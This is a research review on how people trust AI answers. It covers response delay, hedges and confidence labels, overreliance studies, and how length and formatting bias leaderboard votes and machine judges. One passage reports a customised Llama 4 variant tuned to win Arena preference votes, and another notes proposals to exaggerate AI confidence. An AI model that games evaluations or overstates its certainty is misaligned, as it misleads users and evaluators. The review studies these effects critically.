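In the first experiment, response speed strongly affected how confident the agent seemed. Each extra second before a choice lowered its perceived confidence by about ten points, slightly more for the robot than for the person. People tend to answer faster when they are sure, so the participants were using a cue that works for humans.

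It is less clear how people interpret a chatbot's speed. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes two opposite views, that speed suggests competence and that a delay suggests careful thought. It also cites 2020 work by Efendić and colleagues on prediction algorithms. People thought a slow algorithm was making an effort but gave it no credit, because they thought prediction should be easy for an algorithm.

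*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) varied the delay before replies that were all written by one model. Moderate pauses could make a reply seem more useful, while very long waits could look inefficient. Trust ratings stayed high even after 20 seconds. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants saw a chatbot display its thinking and commonly took the time it spent as a sign of effort. Those using a chatbot designed to seem expert thought it was working on a good suggestion, while those using an emotionally supportive one felt it was pausing to understand them.

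People may read delay as doubt in one experiment and as care in another because the tasks differ. Someone choosing between two patches doesn't have to compose an answer, so a slow choice suggests a difficult one. Advice on a personal problem takes some thought, so an instant reply can seem careless. In either case, the delay may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. A chatbot's delay depends on server load and on how much reasoning the model writes before it replies. If a model writes more reasoning for harder questions, its slow answers could be wrong more often than its fast ones.

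### How an AI answer replaces "I don't know"

Readers who assume that an AI is sure may become surer themselves. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would get wrong. The results therefore show what people do with bad advice, not how often AI gives it. Several stronger models got most of the six questions right when the researchers tried them in July 2026.

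All participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined on 36% of questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. When the experiment was repeated with stored AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, which also measured accuracy, some participants could earn money for right answers.

| Experiment | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": AI | Right: no AI | Right: AI |
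|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, like an AI summary above search results. People's "I don't know" answers became as rare as when they had to ask for the advice.

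People who had the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so it must have led some to give up answers they would otherwise have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. In the fourth experiment, with no money at stake, 41% of the answers that people attempted without AI were right, compared with 7% of those attempted with it. Some of that 7% may have come from the AI, because two of the 18 stored answers mention a green turtle and a white football kit, which the answer key accepts. A person who copied every stored answer could therefore have scored about 11%.

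In the second experiment, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 for people without AI and 76 for people with it, although those with AI answered correctly about a third as often. Shaw and Nave similarly found that using the chatbot for reasoning problems raised people's confidence, even after it had made errors.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough to reply. But they did not vary how fluent the answers were, so their experiments cannot rule out simpler explanations. Participants may have trusted the AI, or felt they had less to lose by guessing when an answer was available. They also did not test an AI that is usually right. With such an AI, it would often be sensible to use its answer instead of saying "I don't know".

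### Confidence in a plan with missing steps

People do not always become more confident in themselves when they see AI advice. In the first experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. They could ask for a plan written by GPT-4, and did so for 81% of the events. The researchers had secretly removed one important step from each AI plan. People who asked for the plan included the missing step 15% of the time, compared with 30% for those who declined it.

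People who decline advice may simply be better planners, so a second experiment randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI plans or not. This time each AI plan lacked three important steps. People who saw an AI plan covered more of the steps in a model answer than people working alone (56% compared with 44%), but fewer of the removed steps (18% compared with 25%). Nothing in a tidy list of steps shows that it is incomplete, and readers seem to have treated it as more or less complete.

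Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in the AI's information. Their confidence in themselves did not differ on average from that of people who saw no advice, after allowing for how confident each group had been beforehand, although Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice raised it too. Among people who began unsure of their planning, those who saw advice ended up somewhat surer than those who didn't, while among people who began sure, they ended up somewhat less sure. AI advice may have affected confidence much more in the film experiments because few people can recall the colour of a cartoon turtle, whereas most adults have some idea of how to plan a dinner party.

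### What changes when money is at stake

In the film experiments, participants in the paid groups gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so answering paid off on average only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. People with AI should have declined most of the questions, but in the fourth experiment they declined 7% and got 79% wrong. That works out to an average loss of about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people without AI.

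When people could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake asked a little less often. In the third experiment, they asked on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. With AI present, payment also raised accuracy in all three experiments that tested it. Paid participants said "I don't know" more often in the third and fourth experiments, which repeated the payment rule with every question, but not in the second, which explained it only once.

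Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know". They found no sign of this. Payment raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by a similar number of percentage points with and without AI, but the increase was small compared with the drop that AI caused.

Incentives seem to have worked better in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which had 450 participants. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of them could earn a 20-cent bonus and got immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's faulty advice, compared with 20% for the other half. Because the bonus and the feedback came together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

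The type of question may also matter. A motivated person can rework a reasoning problem and find the chatbot's mistake, but they cannot work out the colour of a turtle in a film they have never seen. Unless they look it up, the best they can do is say "I don't know".

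## What hedges and confidence scores do to reliance

If readers assume that unmarked answers are certain, developers can respond by marking the doubtful ones. An answer about Australia's capital might use a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra", or an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems to be Canberra". It could also keep its usual wording and carry a percentage, a "low confidence" label or a coloured bar underneath. Strong assertions, such as "It's undoubtedly Canberra", express certainty instead.

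The results of experiments on hedges and confidence scores seem to conflict. In one, a change of wording that included hedges more than halved the acceptance of wrong answers, while in another, confidence labels barely changed what people thought. Much of the difference depends on whether the answers marked as uncertain were the wrong ones, and on what other information readers had.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

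Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of hedge in *I'm Not Sure, But*, an early, widely cited experiment. In September 2023, they asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could search the web. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine but taken almost word for word from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were right.

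For one of these three groups, every answer opened with a plain yes or no. For the other two, a hedge replaced the yes or no in a randomly chosen half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems like").

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
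| Own answer was right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Compared with people who saw no hedges, the first-person group agreed with the AI less often, got more questions right and was less willing to use the system. Impersonal hedges moved agreement and accuracy in the same direction but by less, and those differences could be due to chance. Neither kind of hedge significantly changed people's belief that the system was trustworthy. (The group without AI never saw its answers, so 58.4% is how often they reached the same answer by themselves.)

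Random hedges carry no information about whether an answer is right, but they made people more accurate, probably because this AI was a poor adviser. It was right half the time, while people without it got 74% right, mostly by searching the web. Anything that prompted people to search was therefore likely to help. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

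With a better AI, the same hedges could do harm. Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. When the AI was right, an impersonal hedge lowered readers' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%. When the AI was wrong, it raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. If an answer has probability p of being right, adding the hedge changes the reader's chance of being right by this many percentage points:

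15.2 × (1 − p) − 11.7 × p

The result is positive only if the answer has less than about a 57% chance of being right. A first-person hedge lost 3.0 points on right answers and gained 8.4 on wrong ones, so its threshold is about 74%. These thresholds are rough, because the breakdown was exploratory and its estimates have wide margins of error. Still, they suggest that hedging an answer that is 90% likely to be right would mislead more readers than it helped.

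The comparison within groups also changes which hedge had the larger effect. An impersonal hedge lowered agreement with the answer it was attached to by about 14 percentage points, and a first-person hedge by only 6, a drop that could be due to chance. Yet the first-person group agreed with the AI less overall, possibly because "I'm not sure" also cast doubt on the answers that had no hedge. People in that group agreed with about 56% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges.

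Participants' written comments afterwards fit this explanation. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the hedges to the AI's limits, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, where people more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. Someone who blames the AI rather than the question has a reason to doubt all of its answers, not just the hedged one.

### Uniform and selective hedging

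Random hedges could help the readers in Kim and colleagues' study because those readers had something better than the AI to turn to. But a hedge helps a reader decide which answers to accept only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Bayes' rule applies to hedges as it does to other cues, such as numbered steps or good prose.

In this hypothetical example, the reader accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones without a hedge, and a hedge halves both rates, to 45% and 40%. The system gives 1,000 answers, 700 of them right. The table compares five ways of hedging them.

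| Hedging | Right answers hedged | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overreliance | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 630 | 240 | 80% | 27.6% |
| Every answer | 700 | 300 | 315 | 120 | 40% | 27.6% |
| 200 answers at random | 140 | 60 | 567 | 216 | 72% | 27.6% |
| 200 answers, weakly aimed | 120 | 80 | 576 | 208 | 69% | 26.5% |
| 200 answers, well aimed | 20 | 180 | 621 | 168 | 56% | 21.3% |

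Hedging every answer gives the lowest overreliance in the table, but the reader also rejects 315 more right answers, and the answers the reader still accepts are wrong just as often as before. Random hedging has the same fault on a smaller scale. If a study measured only overreliance, hedging every answer would appear to be the best policy.

Well-aimed hedges stop the reader from accepting 72 wrong answers, but also 9 right ones. They also make the unhedged answers more dependable, since 85% of them (680 of 800) are right. The weakly aimed hedges, with an AUC of 0.55, are barely better than guessing, and they stop the reader from accepting 54 right answers along with 32 wrong ones. A reader who rejects a right answer loses a few minutes if they look it up, but may end up believing something false if they guess.

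The matched wording that Steyvers and colleagues simulated was selective in this sense, and it helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested well-aimed and poorly aimed hedges using recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person describes a piece ("the pink spiral") and an AI tries to pick it from 24 similar ones, but the person cannot see which piece the AI has picked. The 210 participants read the exchanges, judged whether the AI had picked the right piece and chose how they would respond.

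The AI's original messages often just repeated the person's description. With these messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones (AUC 0.50). The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge to the wrong moves only. Participants now accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. The descriptions account for part of this improvement, because a reader who had asked for a pink spiral could see that the AI had picked a blue one.

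The researchers could place these hedges accurately because they knew which moves were wrong, information a working system lacks. For another group, they placed the hedges using the model's own uncertainty estimates, which identified errors with an AUC of about 0.55, similar to the weakly targeted hedges in the table. Participants deferred to these hedges too, but their decisions did not improve. They had no way to know which hedges were misplaced, and the researchers conclude that hedging based on such a weak signal can do more harm than good. However, participants were judging recordings, and in a live game they could have asked the AI which piece it meant.

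### Strong assertions

Even if "I'm not sure" lowers reliance, "undoubtedly" does little to raise it, because readers already treat a plain answer as a confident one. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) report in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, an experiment that varied detail and confidence together. Each of 304 participants rated their belief in 24 statements from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response to each one. Half the statements were factual claims and half were opinions from an online debating forum. The responses were either brief or detailed, and the detailed ones included more facts, figures and citations. Each response was also hedged ("I believe it might be Rio de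 Janeiro"), plain or assertive.

On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an assertive one. Detail added an estimated 3.7 points, with no sign that its effect depended on tone. Plain responses also made people more likely to change sides than hedged ones did, but assertive responses did not reliably do so.

The plain responses that Wu and colleagues call "medium confidence" contained no expression of confidence or doubt, so the result is not an argument for mild hedging. Assertive wording may have done worse because people say "undoubtedly" only about claims that someone might question, so the word can remind readers that the claim is open to doubt.

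The experiment measured persuasion, not overreliance. The AI was always right about the factual claims, even when it hedged, so readers who moved towards its position were moving towards the truth. The opinions had no correct answer. Across both kinds of statement, people moved away from the AI's position in 23% of cases after a hedged response, compared with less than 18% after a plain or assertive one. Some of them had misread which side the AI was on, but hedging still made moving away more common after the researchers accounted for that.

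### How context changes the meaning of a hedge

Hedges had a far larger effect in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game than in Kim and colleagues' study, where they lowered agreement by six points. Players relied on an agent's answer 95% of the time when it opened with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's", and 10% of the time when it opened with one such as "It could be". But the players saw only the opening phrase, while Kim and colleagues' participants saw a full answer with links and could search the web.

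Players in the game also interpreted the same phrase differently depending on which system used it. Fifty people played with two agents that answered the same 30 questions. Both agents used moderately confident phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" for 20 questions. For the other ten, one sounded certain and the other doubtful. Players relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when the otherwise certain agent used them, and 57% when the otherwise doubtful agent did. (The paper's text gives 49% and 54%, which is the same gap.) People probably interpret colleagues the same way, since "I think so" is more worrying from someone who normally says "definitely".

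Players also relied on moderate phrases more often for mathematics questions (59%) than for law questions (50%), perhaps because they think of computers as good at calculation. A developer therefore cannot assume that "I'm pretty sure" will produce the same reliance in every subject, even if the system uses the phrase only for answers with a 70% chance of being right.

Languages differ in how much their speakers hedge, and Rathi and colleagues studied how this affects reliance. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers routinely use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers use more emphatic ones. When the researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to express its confidence while answering exam questions, it followed these norms. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions of confidence were hedges, while in Mandarin 80% were emphatic.

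A model that hedges more in Japanese does not necessarily make its readers more careful. The researchers had bilingual people, 45 for each language, play the trivia game partly in English and partly in French, German or Japanese. The Japanese speakers relied more on every kind of marked answer in Japanese than in English, including the hedged ones. People who speak Japanese often hedge things they are sure of, so a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt than it is in English, and the players sensibly discounted it.

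The researchers also estimated how often an emphatic answer would mislead someone. They multiplied the rate at which players relied on emphatic answers by the share of GPT-4o's emphatic answers that were wrong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphatic answers that players relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's emphatic answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
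| Estimated share of emphatic answers that mislead | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The Japanese figure is more than 1.5 times the English one, but the estimate combines reliance rates from geography trivia with error rates from exam questions, so no reader ever saw these particular mistakes. It also leaves out hedged answers, which made up most of GPT-4o's answers in Japanese. The estimate shows that an emphatic answer is riskier for a reader in Japanese, but not that Japanese readers accept more wrong answers overall.

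### Labels, percentages and highlighted words

A label or score avoids some of these wording problems because a developer can define it once and show it in the same place every time. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested labels in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. After answering each one, participants saw an AI's answer with a statement of high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on ten of the puzzles.

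On eight puzzles the label matched the answer, with high confidence on a right answer or low confidence on a wrong one. On seven the label was reversed, and on the other five it was medium. Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by only 2 points on those with misleading ones. Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "well-calibrated", but they varied whether high confidence went with right answers, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration.

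Labeling advice "low confidence" made people less likely to adopt the AI's wrong answers, but also much less likely to benefit from its correct ones. The researchers' index of how readily people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one was 0.46 for high-confidence advice and 0.14 for low-confidence advice. A similar index of how stubbornly people kept a wrong answer when the AI was right was 0.53 for high-confidence advice and about 6 for low-confidence advice.

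Over the whole experiment, eight labels matched the answer and seven were misleading, which made them nearly useless as a guide, yet participants kept following them. Participants also rated high-confidence advice more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), while whether the label matched the answer made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 against 2.09). Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the 18-point gap in improvement may come from the puzzles themselves. Because every answer had a label, the experiment also cannot show whether having labels is better than having none.

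Stated certainty can also affect readers' confidence in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their own confidence about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's stated certainty was high than when it was low. Whether the advice was right made a difference of only about a seventh of a point.

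A much larger study found only a slight effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The wrong answer to the physics problem multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, giving an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared instead of 2. Most screenshots indicated high or low confidence through a text label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach".

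People rated the accuracy of low-confidence answers at 3.62 out of 5 on average and that of high-confidence answers at 3.77. This small gap was the same as the one between wrong answers (3.62) and right answers (3.77), so a confidence indicator unrelated to correctness affected people's judgement about as much as correctness did. The researchers found no significant difference between the four formats.

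The effect was probably smaller than in the puzzle experiment because the studies were designed differently. Fregosi and colleagues' participants could compare 20 labels and had to decide each time whether to change their answer. Warren and colleagues' participants saw only one label and rated what they had read. Since Warren and colleagues measured perception, the 0.15-point gap does not show how many people would have acted on the answer.

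People also disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, most of whom preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. One assumed that a very confident AI had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A score could therefore discourage readers like her from checking, even if it was meant to prompt them to check.

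*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that more detailed uncertainty displays do not necessarily make readers more careful. Its 192 participants received eight medical questions, with AI answers that were right half the time. One group saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. A fourth saw no uncertainty information.

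The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The bar and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers without increasing their agreement with the AI, and people who saw the diagram checked less on their own. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers do not establish why shading increased agreement, but when only a few words were red, readers may have taken the rest as confirmed. The shading also reflected how probable each word was, and a model can split probability between two synonyms that state the same fact, or assign high probability to a wrong number.

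### The dispute over voicing doubt

Supporters of voicing doubt can point to a survey of 1,000 American AI users, also by Warren and colleagues, in which 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice. They can also cite Kim and colleagues' finding that first-person hedges reduced overreliance, and the much larger reduction that Poelitz and colleagues achieved with well-aimed hedges and precise descriptions.

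It also seems possible to train models to hedge more faithfully, so that the doubt they state matches their own confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) measured this match on three sets of questions. Models trained to express confidence in words scored 0.73 to 0.78, and one trained to give a number scored 0.78 to 0.81. Such hedges still help readers only to the extent that the model's confidence tracks the accuracy of its answers.

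Sceptics reply that the effects are often small or depend on the setting. Warren and colleagues measured a slight shift, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that the quality of its explanation substantially changed the effect. The Japanese results suggest that a policy tested in English may fail in other languages. Hedges also have a downside when the answer is right, as they did for Wu and colleagues' readers.

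Some researchers have argued for showing more confidence than an AI has. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which exaggerating the AI's confidence sometimes made people more accurate, because people interpret probabilities poorly. Fregosi and colleagues think this is risky where mistakes are serious, since their own participants followed the AI when it was confident but wrong.

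Developers may have a commercial reason to side with the sceptics. First-person hedges made Kim and colleagues' participants less willing to use the system. In the trivia game, 40% of players wanted to work again with the agent that often sounded doubtful, compared with 74% for the one that often sounded certain. But confident errors can also reduce trust. When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer they had seen was right, trust rose by about half a point on a five-point scale if it was right and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell more among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator. The researchers suggest that cautious indicators may be safer.

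Both sides have evidence because they are often describing different hedges. Most of the disappointing results come from hedges or labels that researchers assigned without regard to the truth, or put on answers that were all correct. The best results come from hedges that researchers placed knowing the right answer. A real system's hedges would fall somewhere in between, and the more accurate the system, the better aimed they have to be. Suppose a system is right 950 times in 1,000. If its hedges are like the weakly aimed ones in the table, which fell on 17% of right answers and 27% of wrong ones, they will mark about 163 right answers and 13 wrong ones. A reader who checked every hedged answer would look up about twelve correct answers for each mistake found, which may be worthwhile for a drug dose but hardly for a trivia question. With the well-aimed hedges, the reader would check 57 answers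 and find 30 mistakes.

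## Length, headings and lists

Readers see an answer's length and layout before they read it. A chatbot asked how to bleed a radiator might reply with one dense paragraph, or with the same advice in numbered steps under three headings, with a warning in bold. The second version looks more complete because each heading suggests that the answer has covered one part of the subject. It is also easier to scan, and it looks like a manual, which is usually written by someone who knows the job.

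Headings and numbered lists can help readers. Someone working on a radiator can find step 4 again, see the warning in time and check each step separately. But a language model needs only a few extra tokens to add a heading, whether the text below it is right or wrong. Readers can also easily miss gaps in a tidy list, as they did in Colombatto and colleagues' planning experiments.

Most of the evidence on length and layout comes from people voting for one of two answers. A vote shows which answer someone preferred, but that may not be the one they would believe.

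### How votes become a ranking

The best-known source of such votes is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how a visitor asks a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 26% of the questions in mid-2025 involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics.

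To turn votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a strength, β, and makes the chance of winning a logistic function of the difference in strength:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A wins half the time if the strengths are equal and 60% of the time if it leads by 0.405. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Leaderboards usually convert them to the scale of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 0.405 is about 70 points on that scale.

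A strength estimated this way includes anything that wins votes, so a model that writes attractive answers can get the same score as one that is often right.

### Holding style constant

LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, tried to separate the two. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four terms to the model, for differences in length, lists, headers and bold text:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where

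s = (β_A − β_B) + γ_length·z_length + γ_lists·z_lists + γ_headers·z_headers + γ_bold·z_bold

Each z starts as the difference between the two answers' values for a feature, divided by the sum of those values. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalises each measure so one unit is roughly a typical difference between two answers. Each γ is the weight voters give to the corresponding feature.

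The regression can separate a model's strength from its style because each model's answers vary in length. If model A beats model B more often on questions where A's answer is longer, the regression attributes that difference to length and any remaining difference to the models themselves.

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues updated the weights and added terms for emojis and tone. The table's last column applies their figures to two equally strong models.

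| Feature | Weight, August 2024 | Weight, April 2025 | Chance of winning with a one-unit advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 55.9% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 50.5% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 50.3% |

Length matters far more than formatting. LMSYS found larger weights for formatting when it left length out of its analysis (0.111 for lists, for example), presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

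Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and its answers typically have a one-unit advantage on all four features. The 2025 weights add up to 0.301. Subtracting that from A's lead of 0.405 leaves 0.104, so with style held constant A would win about 52.6% of the time. Its lead on the chess scale would shrink from about 70 points to 18.

### How the rankings moved

When LMSYS controlled for style in 2024, some models' ranks changed a lot. The table gives the overall ranks of five models, all long since superseded, before and after this adjustment. Models can share a rank.

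| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style helped two small models share sixth place with the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it did not explain the first-place ranking.

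Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows a similar pattern among newer models on another leaderboard. The votes came from people who were already chatting with a model when the software offered them a second answer to compare. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. When Scale AI controlled for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone, but stayed ninth with all three controls.

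A developer who knows what voters like can also tailor a model to their preferences. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" appeared on the Arena leaderboard. LMArena, which ran the site, said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests, said it would add the version Meta had released for download, and changed its rules. When Chen, Chiang and colleagues controlled for style and tone, the experimental version dropped in rank.

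Two rankings, both without style control, give a rough idea of what the customising achieved. In the one published in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, based on mid-2025 data, the experimental version came ninth, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash came fifth of 13 models and a standard Llama 4 Maverick came last. The comparison is only suggestive because the voters and questions differed.

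Style control needs regular updates because the weights given to style features depend on the setting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model for AI search, where style affected votes differently. In May 2026 the site added terms for two other biases it had found in contests that interrupt an ordinary chat: voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation.

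### People and machine judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge answers, and the two respond to style differently. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six machine judges with the human votes on 5,000 Arena questions. They assumed that a judge's score is a multiple of the score people would give, plus an adjustment for features of the text:

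judge's score = β × human score + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × bold text + …

A negative γ means that people value the feature more than the judge does. People gave more credit for length than the judges did, with γ ranging from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for the small GPT-4.1 nano. Every judge gave more credit for bold text than people did, with γ from 0.25 to 0.77. Maia Polo and colleagues found no significant differences on technical questions, but they had fewer votes on those.

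*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of machine judges, found that GPT-4o mini favoured longer answers more strongly than people did, by 11.3 points, while two other judges favoured them slightly less than people did. Maia Polo and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4o mini favoured longer answers less than people did. The regression held people's overall preference and other features of the text constant, and the two studies used different questions and languages, so each result may be right for its own setting. People can also strongly favour longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, they judged the longer of two Hindi answers more relevant 85.6% of the time.

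### Whether longer answers win because they are better

Voters may prefer a longer answer because of what the extra words say. LMSYS acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. Its regression accounts for the usual difference in quality between two models, but if a model writes more on the questions it answers best, the weight for length will include some of that quality, and holding style constant will remove credit the model deserved.

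Comparing only evenly matched models partly separates the effect of length from that of model strength. Liu (2026), in *chatbot arena analysis*, tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 Arena votes from 11 features that a program can count or score without understanding the answer, such as words, headers and hedges. The AUC was 0.656, where guessing would give 0.5, and the features explained only about 4% of the variation in votes. Between models with similar overall win rates, the AUC fell to 0.585 and the weight for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Much of the apparent benefit of length therefore seems to come from stronger models writing more. An AUC of 0.585 supports the claim that formatting affects some votes between evenly matched models, which is weaker than Liu's conclusion that it decides the winner.

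In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The raters may have missed the errors, and a very short answer may really be less useful, so the result doesn't show that they preferred false answers.

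In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged them. When comparing two answers, the lawyers chose the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. The better answers were also longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker answer in some pairs to reverse which was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of these new pairs.

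The lawyers originally preferred the better answer more often than the 50% expected by chance, and about 66% of that excess was associated with length. If that share held for all the comparisons, length would account for about 11 of the 17 percentage points. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Rewriting a legal memo to make it longer may also add arguments, so even this design didn't hold content fixed. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the whole 66% as bias, because good legal work often needs room for exceptions and detail.

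Researchers can control correctness more tightly when the judge is a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) pairs short and long correct answers to the same question with a wrong answer. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was of ordinary length, but usually chose it when it was padded. Some newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the bias toward long answers, had the opposite bias and scored short wrong answers above correct ones.

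Steyvers and colleagues' experiment is still the closest thing to a test of human readers with fixed content. Longer explanations of the same chosen answer raised people's confidence without helping them spot errors. The experiment varied length and used plain sentences, so it did not test formatting. The votes suggest that headers, lists and bold text have small effects on preference, but the votes don't compare the same claims with and without headings.

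### Preferring an answer and believing it

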